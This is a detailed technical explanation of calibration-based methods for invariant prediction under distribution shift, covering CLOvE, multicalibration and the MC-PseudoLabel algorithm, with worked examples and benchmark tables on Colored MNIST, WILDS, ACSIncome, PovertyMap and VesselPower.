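With labels coded as 1 and −1, this predictor has an IRMv1 penalty of zero in both environments. Its predictions are slightly too low in the first row and too high in the second, and the errors cancel when weighted by the prediction. Its mean squared error in training is 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the best predictor that uses only the digit, so it scores better under IRMv1. In the test environment its error rises to 0.76, while the digit-only predictor's error is still 0.36. Checking calibration in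 each environment would rule this predictor out because of the second row.

### Calibration and invariance

Wald and colleagues call a predictor invariant if, for every value v that it gives in two environments, the average label among cases with that value is the same in both. Their Lemma 1 shows that a predictor calibrated in every environment is invariant, since the average label is v in all of them. Conversely, if a predictor is invariant, replacing each v with the shared average label calibrates it in every environment without raising its mean squared error in any of them.

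With squared error or the usual logistic loss, calibration in every environment is the invariant risk minimization (IRM) condition with the predictor's own output as the representation. An analyst can easily measure the calibration error in each environment from labelled cases.

A constant prediction can still pass this test if all environments have the same event rate, so any method based on this idea must also reward accuracy.

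### How many environments are enough

In two settings with normally distributed inputs, linear predictors and unlimited data, Wald and colleagues prove that a predictor calibrated in the training environments ignores spurious variables. In general, calibration in those environments alone does not show this.

Theorem 1 assumes a yes/no label with the same event rate in every environment. Some inputs have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while d spurious inputs have means and covariances that vary between environments. The predictor applies an invertible function, such as a logistic curve, to a weighted sum of all the inputs. If it is calibrated in more than 2d environments, its weights on the spurious inputs must be zero, unless the environments are arranged in a way that would have probability zero if they were chosen at random.

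The case of one spurious input shows why variety helps. Let its mean be μ_e for cases with the event and −μ_e for the rest, let its variance be σ_e², and let w be its weight in the sum. The other inputs contribute a mean of m and a variance of s² to the weighted sum. A predictor that isn't constant can be calibrated in every environment only if

(m + wμ_e)/(s² + w²σ_e²)

is the same number t in all of them. Multiplying out gives

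wμ_e − t w²σ_e² = t s² − m.

The right-hand side does not depend on the environment, so if w is not zero, the points (σ_e², μ_e) must lie on a straight line. Two points always do, so a predictor that uses the spurious input can be calibrated in two environments. A third environment rules out such a predictor unless the third point lies on the same line.

The shared event rate matters here because if only the event rate differed between environments (label shift), no imperfect predictor could be calibrated in all of them.

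Theorem 2 covers continuous outcomes that depend linearly on c causes, as in the example with V. The distribution of the causes may change freely, and each spurious input is a multiple of the outcome plus noise, with a multiplier that varies between environments. Calibration here also covers the size of the errors, so the predictor must report a variance that is correct in every environment. With more than max(c + 2, d) environments, the only linear predictor calibrated in all of them uses the true coefficients on the causes and ignores the spurious inputs. The theorem also requires the average outcome to be nonzero in every environment and to differ between at least two of them, and it needs a condition that rules out special arrangements of the environments.

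With nine causes, the theorem needs at least 12 environments. The example has two environments, and the average outcome is zero in both. Wald and colleagues describe their theorems as motivation for the method rather than a full justification, since real models are neither linear nor trained on unlimited data.

### Training for calibration in every environment

Wald and colleagues propose three ways to use the idea. The simplest is to train many models and, among those with acceptable accuracy, choose the one with the lowest average calibration error across the training environments.

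Another option is to correct a finished model with isotonic regression. Fitting one increasing function to the pooled data can leave individual environments miscalibrated. Their "robust" version therefore chooses the increasing function z that minimises the largest error in any environment,

max_e (1/N_e) Σ_i (z(f(X_i)) − Y_i)²,

where the sum runs over the N_e cases from environment e. A separate function for each environment would fit better, but nobody would know which one to use in a new environment. The correction also keeps cases in their original order, apart from ties, so it cannot remove a spurious variable from the model.

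The third method changes the training itself. It adds a penalty called CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments) to the ordinary loss. For m cases from one environment, the penalty is

(1/m²) Σ_{i,j} (c_i − q_i)(c_j − q_j) k(q_i, q_j).

Here q_i is the model's confidence in its answer for case i, c_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and k(q_i, q_j) = exp(−2.5(q_i − q_j)²) is close to 1 when the two confidences are similar. If the model is overconfident in many cases with similar confidence, the products are positive on average and the penalty grows, but the penalty stays small if errors among similar cases cancel. The method sums the penalties over environments and multiplies the sum by a weight λ, which the analyst has to choose.

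Wald and colleagues state that the penalty is zero if and only if the predictor is perfectly calibrated in every environment. For yes/no labels, this holds for the predictor's confidence in its answer but not always for its predicted probability of the event. Suppose a predictor gives 0.8 to half of the cases, 90% of which have the event, and 0.2 to the other half, 30% of which do. Its confidence is 0.8 throughout, and its answers are right in 90% and 70% of cases, or 80% overall. The penalty is therefore zero, although both predicted probabilities are 0.1 too low.

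Ordinary temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. Multi-domain temperature scaling, which Yu, Bates and colleagues proposed in 2022, fits a temperature for each environment and then learns to predict the right temperature from the inputs. It adjusts confidence without changing which class is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. It does not look for a stable predictor. An equivalent method for V would divide it by about 1.25 in one environment and 0.75 in the other, which works in the training environments but gives no reason to expect a divisor of −1.

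### Results on coloured digits and WILDS

In the Colored MNIST test, a network has to tell images of the digits 0–4 from images of 5–9. The experimenters change some labels so that the digit doesn't perfectly predict the label, then colour each image red or green according to its label, with exceptions. Wald and colleagues trained 100 models with each method, using randomly chosen settings.

In the standard version, the digit matches the label in 75% of cases, while the colour matches it in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. Both IRMv1 and CLOvE found models close to the best invariant predictor. IRMv1 found more of them, possibly because the ranges of settings were not tuned for CLOvE.

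In another version, colour is the stable feature and matches the label in 95% of cases in every environment. The digit matches the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments and in 10% of cases in the test environment. The IRMv1 model with the lowest training objective had a test loss close to that of the spurious solution, while the corresponding CLOvE model was close to the best invariant predictor. When the roles were reversed and the digit matched the label in 95% of cases, CLOvE had difficulty finding the exact invariant solution, because the network misclassified digits about as often as the digit and label did not match.

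WILDS is a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. Wald and colleagues used satellite images (FMoW), scored by accuracy on later years' images in the worst region; tissue images from five Dutch hospitals (Camelyon17), scored on a hospital left out of training; and online comments (CivilComments), grouped by the demographic identities they mention. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs.

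| Dataset and original training | Original model | Isotonic, pooled | Isotonic, robust | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, ordinary | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| FMoW, IRM | 31.3 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Camelyon17, ordinary | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Camelyon17, IRM | 70.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| CivilComments, ordinary | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| CivilComments, IRM | 40.6 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 68.5 |

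CLOvE gave the highest accuracy in five of the six rows. The Camelyon17 results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points under ordinary training and 4.9 under CLOvE. The paper describes the CivilComments scores as worst-case performance in the text and as average group accuracy in the table, so it is unclear which they are.

The task in PovertyMap is to predict a wealth index for places in African countries from satellite images. CLOvE does not apply because the outcome is continuous. Robust isotonic regression raised the correlation between the predicted and true index in unseen countries from 0.832 to 0.834 when applied after ordinary training, and from 0.735 to 0.815 when applied after IRM.

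The gains from CLOvE on the classification tasks are large, but calibration may not explain all of them. Wald and colleagues applied the penalty by fitting a small new network on top of each trained model, using labelled validation cases (60,000 for Camelyon17) that the original training had not used. They did not report results for the same network fitted to the same cases without the penalty, so extra data and extra training may account for part of the improvement. Isotonic regression can benefit less from extra data, yet it also improved most scores. On CivilComments it produced most of the gain, probably by changing the score at which the model classifies a comment as toxic.

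### Multicalibration on the pooled data

Theorem 3.4 of Wu and colleagues expresses invariance as multicalibration on a single source, the pooled data from all environments. Let P(e) be the share of the pooled data that comes from environment e, and let the group functions be the density ratios

h_e(x, y) = p_e(x, y)/p_S(x, y),

where p_S is the density of the pooled data. An analyst can estimate these ratios by training a classifier to recognise the environment from the covariates and the label, since h_e(x, y) = P(e | x, y)/P(e).

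When the conditions are exact, the reweighting identity for joint density ratios makes K1(f, h_e) on the pooled data equal to K1(f) in environment e. A predictor is therefore multicalibrated for all the h_e if and only if it is calibrated in every environment, and such a predictor is invariant by the lemma of Wald and colleagues.

The theorem extends this to approximate conditions. A mapping g* from Φ to predictions is α-approximately invariant if, in every environment, its mean squared error is within α of the lowest that any mapping from Φ achieves there. The resulting predictor is f(X) = g*(Φ(X)).

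For one direction, suppose f is α-approximately multicalibrated for the h_e, and g* gives different predictions for different values of Φ. Then the value of Φ can be recovered from f, so any other mapping from Φ is a remapping of f. By Theorem 3.1, no remapping lowers the squared error in any environment by more than 2√α, so g* is 2√α-approximately invariant. The condition on g* is necessary because a constant prediction can be calibrated in every environment even when a different mapping from Φ would be far more accurate.

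For the other direction, suppose g* is α-approximately invariant, and let D be the smallest share P(e). Then:

1. In environment e, replacing each prediction with the average label at that level lowers the squared error by K2(f), measured in e. Approximate invariance limits this improvement to α.
2. The pooled density is at least P(e) · p_e, so h_e is at most 1/P(e), which is at most 1/D.
3. For each prediction v, let r_v be the share of cases with that prediction in environment e divided by the share in the pooled data. It is an average of h_e, so it is also at most 1/D.
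4. K2(f, h_e) on the pooled data adds up the same squared gaps as K2(f) in e, with each one multiplied by r_v. It is therefore at most α/D.

Wu and colleagues state a bound of √(α/D) instead. In their proof, they bound the square of h_e by 1/D, but that limit holds only for h_e itself. When α is less than D, their bound is still correct but looser. With two equal environments and α = 0.0001, their bound is 0.014, while the direct argument gives 0.0002.

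Their bound can fail when α exceeds D. Suppose an environment supplies 1% of the data, and f gives all its cases the same prediction, which is 0.2 too high and which no other case receives. If every other environment has smaller errors, f is 0.04-approximately invariant. The stated bound is then 2, but K2(f, h_e) is 0.01 × (100 × 0.2)² = 4.

### Accuracy against invariance

An invariant predictor has to give up some information that would help in training, as the sum of the causes gives up V. Theorem 4.3 of Wu and colleagues describes this choice in terms of group functions. Fix a representation Φ and let f_Φ = E[Y | Φ] be the best prediction from it on the source. A group function is feasible for f_Φ if it is uncorrelated with the label at every level of the predictions. The theorem splits every feasible h(x, y) into two parts:

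h1 = E[h | Φ, Y], h2 = h − h1.

The part h1 depends on the inputs only through Φ, and functions of this kind form a class H1. Since f_Φ belongs to H1, a predictor that is multicalibrated for all of H1 has a squared error on the source no higher than f_Φ's.

The part h2 has mean zero given any values of Φ and Y. Functions with this property, together with the constants, form a class H2, which secures invariance. H2 is the span of the ratios p(x | Φ, y)/p_S(x | Φ, y). These ratios describe populations where Φ and the label have the same joint distribution as in the source, but the remaining inputs relate to them differently. A predictor that is multicalibrated for all of H2 is calibrated in every such population. Any calibrated function of Φ, even a constant, is multicalibrated for H2, so this condition alone does not guarantee useful predictions.

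The two hospitals with different scanning policies illustrate the split. If Φ records only whether a patient is in A or B, the weights for the second hospital belong to H2, and the predictor does not use the scan. If Φ also records the scan, functions of the scan belong to H1, and the predictor uses it, which makes it more accurate at the first hospital and less accurate at the second.

Adding inputs to Φ enlarges the set of functions that depend on Φ alone, so the predictor must be accurate in more detail. It also leaves fewer inputs whose relation to the label can change without affecting f_Φ. Wu and colleagues prove both trends for representations that select some of the inputs. For H1, their proof covers only the functions that do not use the label, but these impose the same requirements as the whole class on predictors that depend only on Φ. When Φ contains every input, H2 contains only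 constants, and the theorem guarantees nothing about changes in the relation between inputs and label. When Φ is empty, H2 is as large as possible, but the only guarantee of accuracy is that the predictor does no worse than a constant.

### Environments that the training data do not cover

A predictor that is calibrated in every training environment is also calibrated on every mixture of them. As with the third hospital, the guarantee also extends to some combinations with negative weights, if the result is a valid distribution. The environment with a = −1 is not such a combination, because V is always close to 1.25Y or 0.75Y in the training data, and no reweighting of those cases produces a population where V is close to −Y.

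Calibration in the two training environments is in fact compatible with a bad failure in the test environment. Take the predictor

0.5V + 1.04(S1 − S2).

The predictor is calibrated in both training environments, up to rounding. Its term in S1 and S2 is almost pure noise with respect to Y, and the size of that term makes the slope correct in both environments. In the test environment, the average outcome is −3.1 when the prediction is 3, and the root mean square error is 4.8.

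This predictor can be ruled out by its accuracy in training. Its root mean squared errors are 1.9 and 2.4 in the two training environments, compared with 0.5 for the sum of the causes. Every other linear predictor that gives V some weight and is calibrated in both environments is also less accurate than the sum of the causes. Its mean squared error, averaged over the two environments, is 4.625, which is half the variance of Y, compared with 0.25 for the sum of the causes. So the most accurate calibrated linear predictor uses only the causes. Requiring a correct error variance, as Wald and colleagues do for regression, would also exclude V here, because the errors of any calibrated predictor that uses V differ in size between the two environments.

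But selecting the causes in training guarantees success at a = −1 only if Y depends on the causes in the same way there. Comparing the training environments cannot confirm this assumption about how the data arise. Wald and colleagues state it as a causal graph with no hidden variables, in which the environment can influence the inputs but has no direct effect on the label. In their medical illustration, smoking is a cause of lung cancer, signs of infection on a chest X-ray are a stable effect, and technicians' marks on the image are a spurious one. The assumption allows smoking habits and technicians' marks to vary between hospitals, but requires the effect of smoking on cancer to be the same.

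The population with unrecorded smokers violates this assumption. If all the training hospitals have the same proportion of smokers in group A, comparing them won't reveal that the predictor will be miscalibrated at a hospital where fewer members of A smoke.

In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) question the causal graphs behind invariance methods. These graphs describe how the data arise, but Qin and colleagues want a graph of how a model learns its representation. In their graph, the learned representation depends on both the label and the spurious features, which links the label to those features even without a common cause. They propose to remove this link by weighting training cases with a type of propensity score. As evidence against the common-cause graph, they report that ordinary training fails on coloured digits when 90% of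 the training images follow a colour rule and the test images do not. This evidence is weak, because a model trained in the ordinary way can use colour under either graph.

### Is invariance better than ordinary training?

Kamath and colleagues object that the IRMv1 penalty does not capture the invariance that motivates it. Wald and colleagues cite further work, including *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, which also found that such methods can fail to find invariant relations. Wald and colleagues attribute these failures to the gap between the penalty and the goal, and argue that calibration in each environment narrows it. This answers the example with two features, but their own theorem for spurious variables whose variances are equal within each environment needs one more environment than IRM does.

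The other objection is practical. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many methods under the same rules for choosing settings and emphasised how well ordinary training with data augmentation performed. Most invariance methods have a penalty weight whose right value depends on a target population the analyst has not seen. Wu and colleagues tried several of these methods on the example with V. As the weight increased, the test error of most methods fell and then rose, and the best weight differed between methods.

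Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy in the training environments does not solve the problem, since spurious variables raise that accuracy. On Colored MNIST, Wald and colleagues applied this rule to the pooled models from all their methods. The selected model had an accuracy of 85.4% in training and 11.0% in the test environment.

They then tested their own criterion, average calibration error in the training environments. Across the trained models, its correlation with test accuracy was −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. Among models that met a minimum training accuracy, they chose the one with the lowest calibration error. When the minimum was below 75%, the chosen model had a test accuracy of 65.0%, but test accuracy dropped sharply when the minimum was higher. The best invariant predictor has an accuracy of 75%. The experimenters knew this because they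 had built the dataset, but an analyst with real data would have to guess it.

Wu and colleagues later compared ordinary training with nine existing methods for training on several environments. Following the selection rules of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, they tried 20 random settings for each method and chose the one that performed best on data like the training data.

| Method | PovertyMap, correlation (higher is better) | Income prediction, error (lower is better) |
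|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.48 | 0.487 |
| IRM | 0.38 | 0.466 |

On PovertyMap, none of the nine methods beat ordinary training, but most had standard errors of 0.06 or more, so small differences are meaningless. CLOvE scored 0.46. On the income data, which come from US census records with occupations as environments, eight of the nine methods had a lower error than ordinary training, including CLOvE at 0.455. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that concept shift is especially common in tabular data. Invariance methods have more to correct there, as long as the shift already appears in the training environments.

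## The MC-PseudoLabel algorithm and its results

Methods such as IRM and CLOvE add a penalty to the training loss, and the analyst has to choose its weight without knowing the target. Wu and colleagues designed MC-PseudoLabel to avoid that choice. It repeatedly refits a trained model to altered labels, called pseudolabels, aiming to make the predictions multicalibrated for a chosen class of label-dependent group functions. If the class contains the density ratios of several environments, a predictor that is multicalibrated for the class is calibrated in all of those environments.

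### The algorithm

The algorithm needs labelled source data, a class H of group functions h(x, y), and an initial model, usually from ordinary training. Each round has four steps:

1. Round the model's predictions to a fixed grid, so that the cases fall into bins with a common prediction v.
2. Within each bin, regress the label on the group functions. The fitted values are the pseudolabels.
3. Compute the gain, which is the mean squared error of the rounded predictions minus that of the pseudolabels.
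4. Refit the model to predict the pseudolabels from the covariates alone.

The algorithm stops when the gain no longer falls, and returns the rounded predictions.

Suppose the group functions identify each case's environment perfectly. The pseudolabel of a case is then the average label among cases with the same prediction in the same environment. In the example with the spurious variable V, cases for which the regression on all ten inputs predicts 3 have pseudolabels of about 2.8 in one training environment and 3.3 in the other. If the predictor is already calibrated in both environments, the pseudolabels equal its predictions and the gain is zero.

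Step 2 uses the label to predict itself, so the choice of H matters. In the extreme infeasible case described earlier, H contains h(x, y) = y, so the regression reproduces the labels perfectly, the refit returns the ordinary model, and the gain never falls.

If the group functions do not depend on the label, a sufficiently flexible model can reproduce the pseudolabels exactly. Step 4 then changes nothing, and the algorithm reduces to LSBoost.

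### Why the source error can rise

LSBoost lowers the squared error in every round. MC-PseudoLabel's pseudolabels also have a lower squared error than the predictions, but they contain information about the label that the model cannot get from the covariates. The refit loses this information, so the new model can be less accurate than the old one. If the initial model is E[Y | X], which has the lowest possible source error, any change to it raises that error.

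In the earlier example, Y = X1 + ε1 and X2 = Y + ε2. Let X1 and both noise terms have variance 1, and let H contain the constants and multiples of x2 − y, which equals ε2. The regression in step 2 removes the part of the prediction that comes from ε2. Because the model cannot observe ε2 directly, refitting it to the pseudolabels reduces its reliance on X2. The table follows the algorithm without rounding, starting from the best source predictor. The errors are mean squared errors, and on the target X2 is lower by 3 for the same Y.

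| Rounds completed | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Gain | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.091 | 0.62 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 0.026 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The source error doubles, while the target error falls by almost two thirds. If no shift occurs, the procedure only increases error. The target error is lowest after three rounds, but the algorithm cannot identify this stopping point because it depends on the size of the shift.

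### What the stopping rule certifies

The gain bounds the multicalibration error. Suppose a group function h, whose square never exceeds B, has an average error of a in some bin. As in the analysis of LSBoost, the regression can then lower the squared error in that bin by at least a²/B. Adding up the bins gives

K2(f, h) ≤ B · gain.

Theorem 5.1 of Wu and colleagues states that if the gain is at most α/B, the predictor is α-approximately multicalibrated for every such h in H. This guarantee depends on how small the gain is when the algorithm stops, so a run whose gain levels off at a high value ends without a useful guarantee.

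A predictor can have zero gain and still be inaccurate. In the example with X1 and X2, the constant prediction of 0 has zero gain because ε2 is uncorrelated with Y, so the algorithm would return that prediction unchanged. The method therefore depends on starting from an accurate model.

The certificate is also hard to obtain from small bins. Wu and colleagues start with ten bins and increase the number as long as 90% of the cases are in bins of at least 30. With three equally common environments, each density ratio is at most 3, so B is 9. Certifying a calibration error of at most 0.1 in every environment requires α = 0.01 and a gain of at most 0.0011. But a regression with three coefficients on 30 cases lowers the squared error by about a tenth by chance alone. If the labels in a bin have a standard deviation of 0.2, that is a gain of about 0.004, so even a predictor that meets the condition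 exactly would usually fail to get the certificate. Conversely, a network that memorises its training labels can get the certificate wrongly, because the gain on those cases is almost zero however badly calibrated the network is on new ones.

For neural networks, the paper's analysis of compute treats each training batch as the sample. The regressions then take little compute, and the total grows in proportion to the batch size. But a batch on PovertyMap has 64 images, so even the minimum of ten bins would leave about six images in each.

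### When the algorithm converges

The proof that LSBoost stops relies on its squared error falling every round and being unable to go below zero. This argument fails when the refit can raise the error, so Wu and colleagues prove convergence in a case where they can calculate each round exactly.

They divide the covariates into a part Φ that the predictor should use and a part Ψ that it should ignore, and assume that Φ, Ψ and Y are jointly normal. The group functions are linear in the covariates and the label, and their average given Φ and Y is constant. In the notation of the previous section, they belong to H2. If the algorithm starts from E[Y | X] and does not round, every predictor in the sequence is linear, and the sequence converges to E[Y | Φ]. After t rounds, the distance to the limit shrinks at the rate Mᵗ, where Ψ can explain a share M of the variance in Y that Φ leaves unexplained.

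In the example with X1 and X2, M is 0.5, and the weight on X2 relative to X1 falls accordingly. If Ψ adds nothing to Φ, M is 0 and one round is enough. The stronger the spurious relation, the closer M is to 1 and the longer the algorithm takes.

For group functions that depend only on Φ, a bound of 2B/α rounds follows from the theory of LSBoost. Neither result covers a class that contains both kinds of function.

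Outside the normal case, the algorithm can get stuck even when a suitable predictor exists. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different scanning policies, let H contain the constants and the density ratio of the second hospital. The best source predictor assigns 0.9 to members of A with a scan and 0.5 to those without. In the first bin, the ratio is 0.78 for everyone with the event and 3 for everyone without it, so a regression on the ratio recovers each label perfectly. The same happens in the other bin. The refit therefore returns 0.9 and 0.5 again, and the next round is identical. Assigning 0.7 to everyone in A would satisfy the condition exactly, and the algorithm would certify that predictor immediately if it started there.

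The problem arises with yes/no labels because, among cases with the same covariates, a group function can take only two values. If these differ, the function's value determines the label. Coarser bins or a less flexible model may avoid the problem, but the example shows that extending the algorithm to classification requires more than changing the loss. Wu and colleagues leave classification to future work.

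### Choosing the group functions

Wu and colleagues propose two ways of building H, depending on whether the training data come with environment labels. If they do, the analyst uses the environment classifier from the previous section, which estimates the probability P(e | x, y) of each environment e. The group functions are all the weighted sums

h(x, y) = Σ_e λ_e P(e | x, y).

This class contains the density ratios of the training environments and all their combinations. Using it assumes that the future shift will resemble the differences between the training environments. Errors in the classifier carry over to the group functions, and the certificate applies to the estimated functions, not the true density ratios.

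Without environment labels, they look for a hidden minority population among the cases that are hard to predict. They fit a simple model f_id, such as a ridge regression, and assume that a case's probability of belonging to the minority is proportional to its squared error. The group functions are

h(x, y) = λ_M (f_id(x) − y)² + λ_S,

where λ_M and λ_S can be any numbers. The method assumes that cases the simple model predicts badly will become more common in the target.

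The assumption fails if the large errors are noise. In the two-group population, suppose f_id correctly assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. In A, its squared error is 0.09 for people with the event and 0.49 for the rest. Weighting by these errors changes the event rate in A from 0.7 to 0.3, and in B from 0.3 to 0.7. The supposed minority is therefore the population with swapped rates from earlier, although the source contains no hidden groups. Because f_id fails on that population and a constant prediction of 0.5 passes, a procedure that enforced this condition would discard the only useful information in the data.

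With continuous labels, the noise is harmless if it is symmetric. If f_id and the final predictor agree, this condition requires the errors around each prediction to have no skew. Incomes and other quantities with a long upper tail are unlikely to meet it.

### The run on synthetic data

Wu and colleagues first ran the algorithm on the data with nine causes and the spurious variable V, using a linear model and a small neural network as the environment classifier. At step 0, cases with the same prediction had different pseudolabels in the two training environments. By step 4, this difference had disappeared. The pseudolabels' relation to V also became weaker and more similar across the two environments, so the refitted model increasingly relied on the causes.

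A direct calculation is consistent with this speed. If the classifier recognised the environments perfectly, the coefficient on V would fall from 0.30 to about 0.10 in the first round and below 0.005 by the fourth. The first round would reduce the root mean square error in the test environment from 1.90 to 0.79. The convergence theorem does not cover this run, because pooling two environments with different coefficients on Y does not produce normally distributed data, and the classifier's probabilities are not linear.

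MC-PseudoLabel's test error on these data was about as low as that of the competing methods with their best penalty weights, which an analyst could find only by checking each weight on the target. The test is favourable to MC-PseudoLabel, though, because the data contain a single spurious variable, the training environments differ only in how that variable relates to the label, and the causes predict the label equally well everywhere.

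### Income and poverty benchmarks

ACSIncome, the first of three real benchmarks, is the census income task from the previous section, with data on Californians. Wu and colleagues trained on workers in science professions, protective services and education, and tested on those in the military. Average incomes are similar in all four groups, but the relation between income and weekly working hours differs greatly.

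| Occupation | Use | Average income ($10,000) | Correlation of income with hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science professions | Training | 4.8 | 0.38 |
| Protective services | Training | 4.6 | 0.51 |
| Education | Training | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Military | Test | 4.5 | −0.30 |

Because average incomes are so similar, a mixture of the training occupations could hardly have a negative correlation. Like the synthetic test, this one therefore goes beyond ordinary mixtures of the environments.

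In PovertyMap, the satellite-image task, the environments are urban and rural areas. Both occur in training and testing, but the test images come from different countries. The group functions therefore describe the urban-rural difference, while the main shift is between countries. The score is the correlation between predicted and true wealth in the area type where it is lower. Rescaling the predictions does not change a correlation, so the score does not measure calibration.

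Wu and colleagues repeated their search over 20 random settings three times on ACSIncome and used five-fold cross-validation on PovertyMap. The table shows the results when they chose settings using data like the training data, and when they chose them using validation data from the target. Group DRO trains for the environment with the highest loss. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Method | ACSIncome error, training validation | ACSIncome error, target validation | PovertyMap correlation, training validation | PovertyMap correlation, target validation |
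|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.487 ± 0.009 | 0.452 ± 0.012 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 ± 0.005 | 0.450 ± 0.005 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.51 ± 0.06 |
| Group DRO | 0.481 ± 0.035 | 0.433 ± 0.013 | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 0.42 ± 0.12 |
| MC-PseudoLabel | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.411 ± 0.011 | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.50 ± 0.06 |
| Ordinary training on target data | – | 0.332 ± 0.001 | – | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

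The ACSIncome result is the strongest evidence for the method. With training validation, MC-PseudoLabel beats ordinary training by more than four standard errors and CLOvE, the best competing method, by about 2.6. It closes 38% of the gap between ordinary training and a model trained on military incomes. Its lead is less certain under other selection rules. With target validation, it beats Group DRO by only 1.3 standard errors. When models are selected by their performance in the worst training environment, MC-PseudoLabel has an error of 0.425 and Group DRO 0.449, a difference of just over one standard error.

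Three repetitions also give only rough standard errors, which reflect random variation in training and selection but not in the choice of target. All the ACSIncome figures come from one test occupation, chosen for its unusual relation between hours and income, so they don't measure how well the method would do on a fifth occupation that resembled the first three.

On PovertyMap, MC-PseudoLabel improves on ordinary training by 0.02, which is much smaller than the standard errors, and with target validation, CLOvE scores slightly higher than MC-PseudoLabel. Much of the variation comes from differences between the folds, so comparing the methods fold by fold might reveal a consistent difference that the averages alone do not show. Every method scores far below the 0.71 of a model trained on target data.

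The PovertyMap protocol also changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes and ran the selection once per fold. The published paper fixes both settings at the benchmark's standard values and describes several runs per fold. But the results for the competing methods are identical in the two versions, while MC-PseudoLabel's changed slightly, so it is unclear whether every method followed the same protocol.

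### Ship power and the link between source and target error

VesselPower, the third benchmark, involves predicting a merchant ship's power consumption from navigation and weather data. The training and test data differ in time and wind speed. There are no environment labels, so Wu and colleagues used group functions based on the squared errors of a ridge regression. The weather and navigation records are real, but the power figures come from a physics simulation. If the predictor received every input to the simulation, the shift between training and test data would be covariate shift, so any concept shift must come from inputs the predictor lacks.

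The comparison methods train without environment labels. CVaR minimises the average loss over the worst-predicted share of cases, and χ²-DRO guards against moderate reweightings of the source. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a second model with more weight on cases the first predicted badly. Tilted training also gives more weight to large losses, and C-Mixup trains on blends of similar cases. The table gives root mean square errors in megawatts, except in the last column, which gives R², the squared correlation between source and target error across models trained with different settings and random seeds.

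| Method | Error, training validation | Error, target validation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.92 ± 0.23 | 1.86 ± 0.19 | 0.50 |
| CVaR | 1.69 ± 0.18 | 1.49 ± 0.10 | 0.62 |
| JTT | 1.75 ± 0.27 | 1.58 ± 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Tilted training | 1.72 ± 0.21 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 0.60 |
| χ²-DRO | 1.69 ± 0.20 | 1.56 ± 0.06 | 0.74 |
| C-Mixup | 1.72 ± 0.15 | 1.56 ± 0.08 | 0.67 |
| MC-PseudoLabel | 1.61 ± 0.20 | 1.52 ± 0.16 | 0.96 |
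| Ordinary training on target data | – | 1.18 ± 0.01 | – |

MC-PseudoLabel has the lowest error with training validation, but it beats ordinary training by only 0.31, about one standard error, and the best competing methods by 0.08, which is well within the noise. With target validation, CVaR has slightly lower error.

Wu and colleagues put more weight on the R² of 0.96. Under covariate shift, models that do better on the source usually do better on the target, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Earlier work found that the pattern breaks down under concept shift, which makes it hard to choose a model using source data. Wu and colleagues argue that MC-PseudoLabel restores the pattern.

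The example with X1 and X2 suggests why this could happen. A predictor that multiplies X1 by some number and ignores X2 has the same error on the source and on the target where X2 is lower, so all such predictors lie on one line. Predictors that also use X2 can have lower error on the source but much higher error on the target.

The practical benefit of this link is less clear. Choosing settings on training data instead of target data raises MC-PseudoLabel's error by 0.09, compared with 0.06 for ordinary training, which has an R² of only 0.50. A high R² means that source error ranks the models well, but it does not measure how much error is added by picking the top-ranked one. A high R² can also result from a few badly trained models that have large errors everywhere. Wu and colleagues report the link for one dataset, so it may not hold for the environment-based version of the method.

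MC-PseudoLabel is easier to tune than most of the invariance methods. Its 20 random draws cover only ordinary training settings such as the learning rate, while those methods must also search for a penalty weight between 0.001 and 100. The analyst still has to choose the group functions, the environment classifier or simple model, and the bins. Wu and colleagues used the same binning rule in all experiments, but an analyst with a new problem cannot tell from source data whether the group functions match the target.

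### Later work on calibration under shift

All the MC-PseudoLabel results above come from its developers' own runs on three regression datasets, and their tables report prediction errors and correlations, not calibration on the target. Later papers have taken up the idea without repeating these tests. Guy and colleagues, for example, cite the work as one formulation of a benefit of multicalibration that they call "in-distribution generalization". The name fits the theory, since a density ratio only reweights existing cases. Ye and Li's more recent transfer guarantee covers only shifts in the covariates.

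A similar problem arises when a language model attaches a confidence score to its answer, with the label being whether the answer is correct. *CALIBER* (2026) presents a method for calibrating a model's confidence before and after it reasons about a question. The training data were mathematics problems, and the tests included three other sets of questions. The table gives results for the baseline, the 7-billion-parameter base model.

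| Test | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 35.7% | 0.419 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 62.9% | 0.276 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5.1% | 0.720 |

The base model answers only one SimpleQA question in twenty correctly, and if it is overconfident at every level, its average confidence on the test is about 77%. The paper concludes that the method improves calibration on the shifted tests without giving every answer the same average confidence. It reports calibration errors for each test as a whole, which do not show whether confidence matches accuracy within groups of questions.

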